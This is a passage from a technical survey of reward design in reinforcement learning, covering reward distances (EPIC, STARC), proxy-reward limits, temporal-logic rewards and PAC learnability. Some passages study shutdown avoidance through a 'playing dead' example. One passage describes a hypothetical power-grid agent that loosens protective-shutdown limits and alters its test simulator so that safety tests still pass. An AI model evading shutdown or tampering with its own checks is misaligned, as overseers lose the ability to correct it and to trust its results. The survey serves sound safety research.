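Any potential-based term drops out of this expression. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards, which also removes differences in scale, and defines the distance as √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

Skalse and colleagues prove a general regret bound for EPIC. If the second reward ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁, then replacing π₁ with π₂ loses, under the first reward, at most

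U × (size of the first reward) × (EPIC distance).

The size is the square root of the sum of the squared rewards. The same constant U works for all transition probabilities, so a small distance limits the loss in every environment in the class. But the size of the reward may greatly exceed what the agent can gain in a particular environment.

For example, suppose an agent repeatedly pulls one of two levers, and after each pull a fair coin determines whether the next state is heads or tails. Both rewards give 100 for heads and −100 for tails. The first adds 1 for pulling the left lever, and the second adds 1 for pulling the right one. The agent can't influence the coin, so the optimal policy is "always left" under the first reward and "always right" under the second. At γ = 0.9, an agent that optimizes the second reward loses 10 under the first, which is the whole difference between the best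 and the worst policy. Yet with equal weights the EPIC distance is only about 0.005, because the coin terms dominate both rewards.

Skalse and colleagues use this kind of construction to prove that in every environment, rewards with opposite rankings can be arbitrarily close under EPIC. They conclude that EPIC lacks the guarantee that matters, because a loss should be measured relative to the total the agent could gain. I would give this objection less weight than they do when a designer works with a whole class and the reward has a fixed unit. A loss of 10 dollars, for example, is the same loss in every environment. The small distance also reflects the rewards' agreement elsewhere in the class. In a machine where the left lever always brings heads and the right lever always brings tails, both rewards make "always left" optimal.

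The EPIC distance between two rewards can also be large when they lead to the same behaviour. Suppose there are two states, and pressing a button in the first earns 1 if the agent stays there and 0.1 if it moves to the second. A second reward swaps these two numbers, and both rewards are 0 everywhere else. Under either reward, every press in the first state has the same positive expected reward, whatever the transition probabilities, so both rank policies by how often and how early they press. This is an instance of a counterexample by Skalse and colleagues. With two actions, equal weights and γ = 0.9, the EPIC distance is about 0.70, almost the same as for two uncorrelated rewards (0.71). The difference between the two rewards is not potential-based, but for this particular reward it is harmless in every environment.

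### A distance for known transition probabilities

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that also use the transition probabilities. In a single environment, two rewards rank all policies identically exactly when they differ by a potential-based term, a positive factor and a redistribution of reward among the possible next states that leaves each action's expected reward unchanged. The coin payments are such a redistribution, and so is the difference between the two rewards on the slippery grid. A STARC distance removes all three. One way to do so is to choose any fixed policy, compute its expected return V(s) from each state, and replace the reward for action a in state s with the expected value of

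R(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γV(s′)

over the next states s′. Dividing by the size of the result removes the scale. On the lever machine with a random policy, the first reward becomes 0.5 for left and −0.5 for right, and the second becomes the reverse. STARC therefore treats them as opposites.

The regret bound has the same form as before, but the range of achievable returns replaces the size of the reward:

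loss ≤ U × (best return − worst return) × (STARC distance).

Skalse and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For any two rewards, the loss for some pair of policies is at least another constant times the same product. In that environment, the worst-case loss is therefore small if and only if the distance is small.

The two constants and the distance all depend on the environment. To guarantee low regret across a class, the designer would have to bound them in every environment, and a distance of zero in one environment can become the largest possible in another, as on the slippery and the dry grid. Skalse and colleagues suggest using the transition probabilities of the environment where the agent will operate. This is a good way to check a reward for one environment, but it doesn't give a single number for all environments, as EPIC does.

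In practice, the gap between EPIC and STARC distances is moderate. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for a comparable STARC distance. Estimates from samples can be far off. In a simulated robot-arm task, the estimated distance between a reward and a potential-shaped copy of it was about 0.90, although the true distance is 0. The estimate for the opposite reward was 1.71, so the shaped copy was still correctly ranked as closer.

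### When the environment is slightly different

A guarantee that covers all transition probabilities needs no margin for errors in them, but one that covers a narrower class does. In the two-route example, a penalty of 0.5 works only for p below about 0.1515. If the designer believes p is at most 0.15 but it is actually 0.16, the agent takes the wrong route.

In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) study such margins for agents that do not resist shutdown. They model shutdown as a set of states that the agent cannot leave. They call an MDP safe if every policy with regret below ε reaches shutdown within N steps on average, from any starting state.

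The difference between two MDPs can be measured by comparing their states. Two states are close if each action earns a similar reward in both and leads to states that are also close. Two MDPs are close if every state in each has a close counterpart in the other. The MDPs can have different numbers of states, so the deployment environment can include details that the test environment lacked.

Gunter and colleagues prove that for every safe MDP there is a distance δ within which a changed MDP is still safe, provided that no other state in the changed MDP is within √δ of a shutdown state. In any such MDP, every policy with regret below ε/2 reaches shutdown within N + 1 steps on average.

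The "playing dead" example shows why the condition is necessary. It adds a state that looks almost exactly like shutdown, and every transition that used to lead to shutdown now leads there instead. In the new state, one action earns a tiny reward and has a tiny chance of returning the agent to normal operation. If that chance is 0.001 per step, the agent stays there for 1,000 steps on average. With discounting, resuming normal operation so far in the future hardly affects the distance between the two MDPs. The new MDP is therefore very close to the old one, but its near-optimal policies never shut down.

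In the formal example, no policy can reach shutdown any more because the change has removed every path to it, although the name suggests an agent that evades shutdown. The agent does choose the action that lets it escape. For a designer, this means that a test of whether the agent has stopped can pass for a long time in an environment where the agent has not stopped.

The positive result leaves the size of δ unknown, and Gunter and colleagues warn that it may be too small to be useful. Their definition of safety is also weak. Adding a one-in-a-million chance of shutdown to every step makes any MDP safe with N equal to a million, and an agent that resists shutdown for a while before giving in can also count as safe.

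They have a second result for a fixed policy, such as a trained language model, where safety means the probability of eventually shutting down. Let λ be the long-run share of unfinished runs that continue for another step. If there is one shutdown state, a sufficiently small change in the transition probabilities lowers the probability of shutdown by at most the total change times

(1/(1 − λ)) × (1 + 1/(1 − λ)).

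This factor is 110 at λ = 0.9 and 10,100 at λ = 0.99. A total change of 0.001 could therefore cause a loss of up to 11 percentage points at λ = 0.9, and at λ = 0.99 the bound is too weak to rule out any loss. The guarantee is much stronger for agents that shut down quickly than for agents that run for a long time.

### A fixed proxy and a very capable agent

The bounds so far assume a reward close to the true one. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information a designer must supply to get a safe reward at all. They conclude that, under certain conditions, the amount is so large that a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe.

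In Marklund and colleagues' model, the true reward assigns a value between −1 and 1 to each outcome, which can be a whole history of observations. The designer gives the agent a proxy reward, which may depend on the true reward but contains no further information about the environment. The agent then learns which environment it is in and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The same proxy therefore applies across a whole set of environments, but Marklund and colleagues judge it by its average result rather than its result in each one.

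The paper compares the agent with two baselines. One is the best policy that uses no information about the environment or the true reward. For example, a robot with an untrained network falls over and lies on the floor. The other is an agent that knows the environment perfectly and optimises the best reward chosen without any information about what the designer wants. The paper assumes that the first is harmless and that the second is disastrous, because such a capable agent would rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal. A catastrophe is a result below some threshold between those of the two baselines.

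The simplest version of their theorem shows where the information goes. Each outcome is safe (value 1) with a small probability q and otherwise unsafe (value 0), independently of all the others. In any given environment, the agent can bring about only a fraction p of the outcomes, and the designer doesn't know which. The agent takes the outcome with the highest proxy reward among those it can reach. The top of the proxy's ranking must therefore contain mostly safe outcomes to a depth of about 1/p, and the designer has to supply information for each of them. To achieve an average value of at least v, the proxy must contain at least

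(1/p) × [v log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q))]

bits of information about the true reward. If one outcome in a trillion is safe, the agent can reach one in a billion, and v is 0.5, this comes to about 19 billion bits, or 2.4 gigabytes.

That is a lot for a hand-written reward, but not for one learned from a large dataset. For an agent that maintains software, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer would need millions or billions of outcomes. But the formula counts the information needed to pick out some safe outcome, not to write one down in full. For this to take a terabyte, only about one in 2 to the power of eight trillion outcomes could be safe. Their conclusion that the amount is prohibitive depends on how rare safe outcomes are, which they don't estimate.

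The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another. Marklund and colleagues relax this by grouping outcomes that share the same value, so that p becomes the chance that the agent can reach a given group. They argue that grouping changes little if all the outcomes in a group tend to be reachable or unreachable together. That condition does not describe many tasks in this report well. The outcomes that satisfy "Reach the goal without touching an obstacle" form one enormous group, and in most environments a capable agent can reach at least one of them. With p close to 1, the bound drops to a few bits. However, the designer still has to supply the labels for goals and obstacles, and in a complicated world those labels may contain much of the missing information.

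Earlier results on proxies are milder. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2022 theorem that if two rewards never rank a pair of policies in opposite orders, then either they rank all policies identically or at least one of them rates all policies equally. Almost every imperfect proxy therefore gets some comparison wrong, but the mistake may be trivial. They also cite Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who showed that under certain assumptions, a proxy that omits some relevant features can lead to arbitrarily bad results. If a proxy is within δ of the true reward on every transition, the bound of 2δ/(1 − γ) holds however capable the agent is. These results are consistent with the 2026 theorem. When outcomes have independent values, a proxy that is accurate everywhere must contain information about every one of them, and the theorem measures how much information that requires.

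The theorem does not apply when a designer watches the agent in its actual environment and keeps correcting the reward, because the proxy then contains information about that environment. Marklund and colleagues consider this continual correction promising. To show how hard it is to do without it, they describe an agent that manages software for a power grid. Its proxy counts outages and requires the code to pass simulated safety tests. The agent reduces outages by loosening the limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. A designer can correct each such failure once it is known, but can't list them all in advance.

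Their other remedy is to limit how hard the agent optimises by penalising it for moving away from the best uninformed policies. They prove that with a suitable penalty, even a very small amount of information can produce a better result than these policies do. The proof requires that some of these policies turn out better than others, and it shows only that a suitable proxy and penalty exist. A designer would still have to find the right penalty strength, which may differ between sets of environments.

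## Rewards computed from a logical description of the task

A designer who has labels for goals and obstacles can write the task as a logical formula about those labels and let a program compute the reward from it. The formula stays the same across environments, and only the labelling changes. These rewards usually need memory, because most tasks depend on what has already happened.

### A task that needs memory

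Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, give the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. From home, the car can stay where it is or drive to the station, and from the station it returns home. Suppose the designer judges policies by their average reward, the mean undiscounted reward per step over an unlimited time. A car that does the task ends up staying at home forever, so its average is the reward for staying at home, the same as for a car that never leaves. Any Markov reward that makes the right policies optimal therefore also makes never leaving home optimal, even if the designer knows the environment exactly.

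A reward machine solves the problem because its internal state can count the visits. It gives a reward of 1 per step while the count is one, and 0 otherwise. The long-run average reward is then 1 if there is exactly one visit, and 0 if there are none or more than one. A designer can write this three-state machine by hand, but for longer tasks it is easier to write a logical formula and generate the machine from it.

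### Four formulas

Linear temporal logic (LTL) extends ordinary logic with operators for time, such as "eventually", "always" and "until". A formula describes an infinite run of the agent.

| Formula | In symbols | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Eventually goal | ◇goal | Get an underpowered car to the top of a hill |
| Always not bad | □¬bad | Keep a pole balanced on a cart |
| Not bad until goal | ¬bad U goal | Reach the dock without touching a table on the way |
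| Always eventually dock | □◇dock | Keep returning to the dock, forever |

Designers can also nest the operators, as Littman and colleagues do for a taxi: "eventually (pick up the passenger, and eventually deliver the passenger)". A run either satisfies a formula or it doesn't, so the aim is to maximise the probability of satisfying it. The number of visits to a bad state, which caused the problem with penalties, no longer matters.

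### From a formula to a reward

A program first translates the formula into an automaton that reads the labels of each state the agent visits. For "not bad until goal", the automaton has three states. It starts in "waiting", moves to "success" on reading "goal", and moves to "failure" on reading "bad" without "goal". It never leaves "success" or "failure". If the agent goes from "waiting" to a state with both labels, that counts as a success, because the formula forbids bad states only before the goal. A designer who writes the reward by hand might overlook that case.

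Next, the program combines the automaton with the environment. The result is their product, in which each state is a pair, such as "in the hall, and waiting". This step doesn't require the transition probabilities. The program can run the automaton alongside the agent and add the automaton's state to what the agent observes. In the two-route example, the product allows three runs:

- Route 1: (start, waiting), then (table, failure), then (goal, failure).
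- Route 2 with probability 1 − p: (start, waiting), then (harmless state, waiting), then (goal, success).
- Route 2 with probability p: (start, waiting), then (trap, failure) forever.

Finally, the program attaches rewards to the automaton's moves, here 1 for the move from "waiting" to "success" and 0 for every other move. This reward is Markov on the product, although it depends on history in the original environment. Each route earns the same return as under the earlier rule with one bit of memory, so route 2 is optimal for every p below 1. Littman and colleagues in one place print a₁ (route 1) as the action this formula favours, but their own argument gives a₂ (route 2).

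### Why discounting still causes failures

Both routes reach the goal in the same number of steps, so the discount does no harm there, but in general it does. Alur and colleagues prove that no discounted reward, however much memory it uses, can express even "eventually reach the goal" for all transition probabilities.

In their argument, an agent can either take a quick route to the goal or enter a corridor. If the corridor is a dead end, the quick route must have the higher return, by some margin. Now suppose the agent has a tiny probability ε of reaching the goal at each step in the corridor, so that it is certain to get there eventually. If ε is small enough, the agent will almost certainly still be in the corridor when discounting has made all further rewards negligible. Up to that point, its run is identical to one in the dead end, so memory cannot help. The corridor's return is therefore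 still lower than the quick route's. If the quick route also has a small chance of failing, the agent still takes it, even though the corridor is the better choice.

For example, if the reward is 1 on arrival, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.0001, the expected discounted reward is about 0.01 for an agent inside the corridor and about 0.9 for a quick route that succeeds 90% of the time.

Average reward avoids this problem. The reward is 1 for every step the automaton spends in "success". The steps before arrival don't affect the long-run average, so the average equals the probability of success, which is 1 for the corridor and 0.9 for the quick route. Alur and colleagues prove that a single machine of this kind, which reads only labels, works for "eventually goal" in every finite environment. For "always not bad", the reward is 1 per step until the first bad state and 0 from then on. Like an undiscounted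 reward on arrival, average reward gives the agent no incentive to reach the goal sooner.

### Tasks that never end

"Always eventually dock" is harder to express as a reward because the robot never finishes the task. Suppose each docking earns 1. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018) point out in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that the frequency of such rewards is irrelevant to the task. A robot that docks on every tenth step forever always does the task, but its average reward is only 0.1. A robot that, with equal probability, either docks on every step forever or never docks has an expected average reward of 0.5, although it does the task only half the time.

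Alur and colleagues prove that no machine that reads only labels can solve this. Any such machine must give constant docking a higher average reward than no docking. A robot that keeps docking forever, but rarely enough, earns an average almost as low as if it never docked. Constant docking with a small risk of failure therefore earns a higher average than rare docking that never fails.

For endless tasks, a Büchi automaton has certain accepting moves, and a run satisfies the formula if it makes accepting moves infinitely often. An automaton is deterministic if the labels fully determine each move. Some formulas, such as "eventually always at home", have no deterministic Büchi automaton, but a deterministic Rabin automaton can express them. It has one or more pairs, each with a set of good moves and a set of bad moves. A run satisfies the formula if, for at least one pair, it makes good moves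 infinitely often and bad moves only finitely often.

In 2014, Sadigh and colleagues proposed a separate reward for each Rabin pair, positive for its good moves and negative for its bad ones. Hahn and colleagues show how this can fail, using the example of a robot that starts in one corner of a two-by-two grid. The robot can rest or go. Going takes it to one of the two neighbouring cells, each with probability 0.5 in the simplest case. Both neighbours of the starting cell are goals, and the opposite corner is bad. The robot should settle in either goal without ever entering the bad cell, so the right policy is to go once and then rest, which always succeeds.

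Each pair covers only one of the goals. If the robot reaches the other goal, it does better under that pair's reward by moving again, which takes it to the bad cell half the time and back to the start half the time. Its probability x of reaching the rewarded goal satisfies x = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × x, so x is 2/3. The robot therefore ends up in the bad cell a third of the time, whichever pair the designer chooses.

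### Automata that work with every finite environment

The alternative to a Rabin automaton is a nondeterministic Büchi automaton, which sometimes allows several moves for the same label. It accepts a sequence of labels if some series of choices leads to infinitely many accepting moves. In the product, the agent has to make these choices without knowing which labels will come next, which can make the task look harder than it is.

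*Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2019) gives an automaton that accepts every infinite sequence of the letters a and b, but only through choices that predict each letter correctly. If a fair coin decides the letters, every run satisfies the formula, but in the product the agent would have to guess right forever, which has probability 0.

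An automaton is good for MDPs if this never happens. In every finite environment, the highest probability of an accepting run in the product must equal the highest probability of satisfying the formula. *A Hierarchy of Nondeterminism* (2022) describes the idea informally as nondeterminism that never keeps the player from maximising the chance of an accepting run. Hahn and colleagues list three types of automaton that were already known to qualify:

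- deterministic automata, which leave nothing to choose;
- good-for-games automata, in which the past is always enough to make the right choice, even against an opponent;
- limit-deterministic Büchi automata that meet a few extra conditions. These leave no choices open after the first accepting move.

Choices made without foresight can be enough because the environment is finite. Under a fixed policy that depends only on the current state of the product, the run almost surely enters a region that it never leaves and visits every state there infinitely often. For example, suppose the formula is "a infinitely often, or b infinitely often", and the automaton requires the agent to commit to one letter. The agent can wait until the run has entered such a region, then commit to a letter that keeps recurring.

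Constructing a suitable automaton can take time doubly exponential in the length of the formula, so it may be infeasible for long formulas. But the designer constructs it only once for the whole class, whereas tuning must be repeated for each environment. The number of choices in the automaton also affects learning, because the agent has to try them and may be unable to reverse a bad one. Hahn and colleagues therefore construct "slim" automata with at most two options at each step.

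### A reward with a threshold in every environment

Even with a suitable Büchi automaton, the designer still needs a reward for making accepting moves forever. In the 2018 paper, Hahn and colleagues add a final state, or sink, to the product. After each accepting move, the agent goes to the sink with probability 1 − ζ and otherwise continues. The reward is 1 per step in the sink and 0 elsewhere, so the average reward equals the probability of reaching the sink. An agent that makes accepting moves forever is certain to reach it, while one that makes only k of them reaches it with probability 1 − ζᵏ, which approaches 0 as ζ approaches 1.

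For example, suppose a robot should keep docking forever and can choose between two docks. The old dock works k times and then breaks for good. The new dock never breaks, but the robot has a 50% chance of reaching it and otherwise gets stuck. The new dock is the right choice, and it leads to the sink with probability 0.5 for any ζ.

| ζ | Old dock, k = 20 | Old dock, k = 100 | New dock |
|---|---|---|---|
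| 0.9 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 0.999 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The robot makes the right choice if ζ is above about 0.966 for k = 20 and above about 0.993 for k = 100. For any ζ below 1, a large enough k makes the robot choose the old dock, so no value of ζ works in every environment.

Hahn and colleagues prove that each finite environment has a threshold above which the reward is correct. It is enough that

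(1 − ζ) · f < δ.

Here f is the largest expected number of accepting moves before the run settles, and δ is the difference in success probability between the best policies and the next best. In the example, δ is 0.5, so the formula requires ζ above 0.975 for k = 20 and above 0.995 for k = 100.

Both f and δ depend on the transition probabilities. As Alur and colleagues point out, a designer who doesn't know these cannot choose ζ correctly, and in practice people use a large default value. Replacing the sink with discounting doesn't help, because how close the discount factor must be to 1 also depends on the environment. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, likewise finds it unclear how to choose such parameters in practice. A designer who knows bounds on f and δ for the whole class can still set one value of ζ. If f is at most 100 and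 δ at least 0.01 in every environment, any ζ above 0.9999 works.

If some policy is certain to satisfy the formula, every ζ between 0 and 1 is correct, because only policies that are certain to satisfy the formula are certain to reach the sink. The guarantee therefore holds for all finite environments in which the task can be achieved with certainty.

Even there, ζ can affect learning. Hahn and colleagues tested an environment with 41 states and two paths. The first path consists of accepting moves, but the agent can make no more of them after it ends. The second has no accepting moves but leads to a place where the agent can make them forever. With a low ζ, the agent nearly always reached the sink on the first path as well. After 20,000 episodes of Q-learning, the estimates for the two paths were practically equal, and the policy chose between them at random. With ζ closer to 1, the agent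 learned to take the second path.

### A translation without a parameter

Le and colleagues found a reward that needs no threshold. Their translation turns the states, actions, labels and a deterministic Rabin automaton into a reward machine. Every policy that maximises the average reward then also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula, whatever the transition probabilities are.

The simpler version assumes that the designer knows which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. A program searches the product for regions where the agent can stay forever and satisfy the formula by doing so. In each region, it prescribes one action per state, so that the agent stays inside and keeps visiting every state. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each step in such a region until it first deviates from the prescribed actions, after which the reward is 0 forever.

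Suppose a robot must dock repeatedly, and can either move between a hall and a dock or wait in the hall. The hall and the dock form such a region. If the robot earned a reward of 1 for every step in the region, it could get the highest possible average reward by waiting in the hall forever without docking. To prevent this, the rule prescribes going to the dock and returning to the hall, and stops the reward if the robot deviates. This doesn't exclude any better policy, because a robot in the region can satisfy the formula with certainty.

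The proof has two parts. First, a run has an average reward of 1 only if it eventually stays in a region and follows the prescribed actions, and almost every such run satisfies the formula. All other runs average 0, so a policy's average reward cannot exceed its probability of satisfying the formula. Second, changing any policy so that the agent follows the prescribed actions once it enters a region gives an average reward at least as high as the original policy's probability of satisfying the formula, because runs that satisfy the formula almost surely enter a region. The highest average reward therefore equals the highest probability of satisfying the formula. It follows that a policy whose average reward is within 0.01 of the best also satisfies the formula with a probability within 0.01 of the best.

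If the designer doesn't know which transitions are possible, the machine must also record every transition that has occurred. The program then computes the regions as if no other transitions existed. After a deviation, the reward stays at 0 until a new transition occurs. A region may look closed only because the agent has not yet come across a transition out of it. But an agent that stays there forever will almost surely come across one, and the program then recomputes the regions. In the petrol station example, the car earns nothing until it has visited the station and then stayed at home for a step. From then on it earns 1 per step, unless it drives to the station again.

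This record makes the machine exponentially large. The petrol station example has two states, two actions and an automaton with three states, so the product has 24 conceivable transitions and there are 2²⁴ possible records, or about 17 million. Each record can occur with any of the three automaton states, and with or without a deviation, so the machine can have up to 100 million states. A program doesn't have to list them all, but an agent that learns a separate value for each would have far too much to learn. Designers often know which transitions are possible, for example from a floor plan, and the machine then needs only four states, the automaton's three and one for deviations. For a different floor plan, the program has to compute a new machine. This is consistent with Alur and colleagues' proof, which rules out only a single machine that reads nothing but labels.

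Most learning algorithms use a discount, so Le and colleagues find the best average reward by solving a series of discounted problems with γ rising towards 1. With probability 1, all solutions from some point in the series onwards are optimal. The threshold that depends on the environment is therefore now in the learning algorithm instead of the reward. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, object that the analysis doesn't indicate when that point comes, and that Le and colleagues did not implement the method. Their own algorithm learns to reach goals without any reward.

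### Operators that expire at random

Littman and colleagues keep the discount and change the logic. In their geometric linear temporal logic (GLTL), each operator has the same chance of expiring at every step. Here μ is the chance of continuing, as in their explanations, although the tables that define their construction use it for the chance of expiring. "Eventually goal" fails if it expires before the agent reaches the goal, and "always not bad" succeeds if it expires before the agent enters a bad state. The reward is 1 when the formula succeeds and 0 otherwise.

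In one test, the agent had to reach a red cell without entering a blue one and then go to a green cell. A row of blue cells partly separated red from green. The optimal policy went around the blue cells to reach red and then straight through them to green, because the formula forbids entering blue cells only until the agent reaches red. An ordinary reward for red and green cells might have led the agent to stop at either one. Combining the formula with the environment increased the number of states from 25 to 98.

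In every finite environment, the optimal policy has the highest probability of satisfying the formula before its operators expire. This also makes the task easier to learn. But the guarantee doesn't cover the probability of ever satisfying the formula, which a different policy may maximise. With μ = 0.99, a route of 5 steps with a 20% risk of failure succeeds in time with probability 0.8 × 0.99⁵, or about 0.761. A safe route of 30 steps succeeds in time with probability 0.99³⁰, or about 0.740, so the agent takes the risky route. It would take the safe one if μ were above about 0.991, or above about 0.996 if the safe route had 60 steps.

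As with ζ, knowing a bound for the whole class helps. Suppose every environment has a policy that maximises the probability of reaching the goal and never takes more than N steps to reach it. The agent's probability of reaching the goal is then at least μᴺ times the highest possible. For N = 30, μᴺ is 0.74 at μ = 0.99 and 0.97 at μ = 0.999.

"Always" also becomes weaker. An agent that has a 0.0001 chance of entering a bad state at each step is certain to enter one eventually. But at μ = 0.99, it satisfies "always not bad" with probability 0.01/(1 − 0.99 × 0.9999), or about 0.99, which is close to the probability of 1 for an agent that is safe forever.

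*Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) finds the meaning of GLTL unclear when operators are nested. It studies discounted LTL, which gives each run a score instead of a random deadline. With a discount factor λ, "eventually" scores λⁿ if a label first appears after n steps, and "always" scores 1 − λⁿ if a label first disappears after n steps. Two formulas joined by "and" get the lower of their scores.

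Under these scores, a policy can partly satisfy contradictory requirements. "Always at home, and eventually not at home" is impossible to satisfy in ordinary LTL. In discounted LTL with λ = 0.99, the best policy is to stay at home for 69 steps and then leave, which brings the scores for both requirements to about 0.5. The agent has to count to 69, or further if λ is higher. The 2023 paper proves that if all operators in a formula have the same discount factor, there is a reward machine whose return equals the score. If the discount factors differ, the optimal policy may need unlimited memory, and then no finite reward machine can replace the formula.

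## Why some guarantees cannot be learned in bounded time

Le and colleagues' translation makes the desired policy optimal for any transition probabilities. But an agent that doesn't know those probabilities still has to find the policy, and a proof about optimal policies doesn't limit how long that takes. For some tasks, no combination of reward and learning algorithm guarantees such a limit.

Researchers usually state these limits in terms of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. The designer picks a tolerance ε and an acceptable chance of failure δ, for example 0.05 and 0.1. An algorithm meets the standard if the designer can calculate in advance a number of steps N after which, with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm's policy is within ε of the best. N may depend on ε, δ, the task and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, which the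 agent doesn't know.

### Staying in a good state forever

Littman and colleagues describe an agent whose task is to stay in a good state forever. It has two actions. Action 1 keeps it there with probability p₁ and action 2 with probability p₂. Suppose p₁ is 1 and p₂ is 0.999999. The agent is certain to succeed if it always takes action 1, but if it always takes action 2 it is certain to fail eventually, after a million steps on average. If both probabilities are below 1, the agent eventually fails whichever action it takes, so the choice doesn't matter.

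If the agent tries action 2 100,000 times, there is a 90% chance that it never slips, in which case its records look the same as those of a perfect action. About 3 million trials would give it a 95% chance of seeing a slip, but if p₂ were 0.999999999, it would need about 3 billion. One slip would prove that the action is imperfect, but the agent can't prove that an action is perfect by running more trials without a slip.

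If the agent earns 1 for each step in the good state, with γ = 0.99, always taking action 1 returns 100 and always taking action 2 returns 99.99. An agent that cannot tell the actions apart therefore loses almost nothing by choosing the wrong one. Littman and colleagues trace this to the Simulation Lemma of Kearns and Singh, which shows that under discounted reward, a sufficiently accurate model of the environment always yields a policy close to the best. The accuracy required depends on the discount. At γ = 0.999999, action 1 returns a million and action 2 only half a million, so the agent again has to detect a one-in-a-million chance of a slip.

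Average reward gives no such protection, because action 1 averages 1 per step and action 2 averages 0. The small reward machine that expresses "always not bad" through average reward is correct in every finite environment, but Alur and colleagues conclude that no PAC algorithm exists for average reward.

### Which formulas an agent can learn

*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) shows that a formula of linear temporal logic is PAC-learnable exactly when it is finitary, meaning that some fixed number of steps H is always enough to decide whether a run satisfies it. "Reach the dock within 100 steps" is finitary. "Eventually dock", "always not bad", "not bad until goal" and "always eventually dock" are not, because however many steps you allow, some runs will still be undecided.

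The proof uses a pair of environments. In both, the agent starts in a waiting state, and every action leaves it there with probability 1 − p. With probability p it moves on, either to the goal or to a trap. In environment A, action 1 leads to the goal and action 2 to the trap, and in environment B the two actions are swapped. The task is to reach the goal eventually, and an agent that knows its environment can do so with certainty.

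Whatever policy the agent follows, its chances of success in A and in B add up to 1, because the action it takes at the moment of leaving is right in exactly one of them. A policy within ε of the best in A, for any ε below 0.5, is therefore not within ε of the best in B. Until the agent has seen a move out of the waiting state, its data are the same in both environments, so in at least one of them its chance of having picked a good policy is no better than 1/2. After N samples, the chance that it has seen no such move is at least (1 − p)ᴺ. Keeping the chance of failure below δ in both environments therefore requires

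N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p).

With δ = 0.1, the bound is 16 samples at p = 0.1, about 1,600 at p = 0.001 and about 1.6 million at p = 0.000001. No single N is enough for every positive p. Better exploration doesn't help, since the bound holds even for an algorithm that can sample any action in any state at will.

Yang and colleagues extend the argument to every formula that is not finitary. They prove that the automaton for each such formula has a loop where staying forever gives one verdict, but leaving after any number of rounds can still give the opposite verdict. Labelling the waiting state with that loop turns the formula into the task of reaching the goal. Finitary formulas can be learned, because each amounts to an undiscounted reward over a fixed number of steps, for which PAC algorithms already existed.

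Yang and colleagues also ran several published algorithms on this pair, with p between 0.1 and 0.001 and up to 100,000 samples, and counted how often the learned policy came within 0.1 of the best. For each p, the success rate rose from 0 to 1 as the samples increased, but smaller p required more samples. They call this growth in samples exponential, but because they reduced p by a constant factor each time, growth in proportion to 1/p, as in the lower bound, would look much the same. In practice, a user who doesn't know p cannot tell how many samples the agent needs.

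### Why a discounted reward cannot stand in for the task

Discounted rewards are PAC-learnable, so it is tempting to translate the task into one and learn that. Alur and colleagues prove that for "always not bad" no translation meets all of these conditions:

- It does not use the transition probabilities.
- It may add states, actions and random moves of its own, but each step in the new environment takes at most one step in the real one. The proof also works for any other fixed number.
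- The new objective has an optimal policy and tolerates small errors in the model, as discounted reward does.
- For every tolerance in the task, some tolerance in the new objective is strict enough to secure it.

Suppose a robot stands on a ledge. It can stay there or jump to the floor, which breaks it half the time and otherwise leaves it safe forever. If the ledge is secure, the robot should stay. If the robot has a one-in-a-billion chance of slipping off at each step, it is certain to fall eventually if it stays, so it should jump. The translation cannot use the slip probability, so it produces the same discounted reward for both ledges. A correct reward makes jumping optimal on the slippery ledge. Because the two environments are almost identical, the same reward makes jumping nearly optimal on the secure ledge, where it halves the chance of staying safe. Making slips rarer brings the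 returns on the two ledges even closer, so jumping falls within any tolerance for near-optimal return on the secure ledge, however small.

Le and colleagues' translation is consistent with this, because it produces an average reward, which is as sensitive to tiny slips as the task is. Alur and colleagues leave open whether a translation could work if one simulated step could take an unlimited number of real steps. They warn that the time a single simulated step takes might then have no bound.

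### Assuming that nothing is too rare

The lower bound on N grows without limit only because p can be arbitrarily small. If the designer knows that every possible transition has probability at least p_min, a fixed number of trials is enough to rule out a slip. An action that can slip goes n trials without slipping with probability at most (1 − p_min)ⁿ. With p_min = 0.01, this falls below 1% at n = 459. Palasamudram and colleagues use this test to decide when an agent is stuck in a loop, and credit Ashok and colleagues with a 2019 PAC algorithm that relies on knowing p_min.

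The assumption shrinks the environment class, and the data cannot confirm it. If the action slips once in a million steps, it will almost certainly not slip in any of the 459 trials. Someone tuning an agent for one simulator can read the smallest probability from the code, but a guarantee for the whole class needs a value that holds in every environment. For a physical robot, nobody has a complete list of rare events.

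A finite bound can also be useless. Palasamudram and colleagues calculate that a single run includes any given transition with probability at least (μp_min/|A|)^|S|, where μ is the share of random actions, |A| the number of actions and |S| the number of states. For 10 states and 2 actions, with μ and p_min both 0.1, that is about 10⁻²³. The probability is much higher in most environments, but the guarantee has to cover the worst case.

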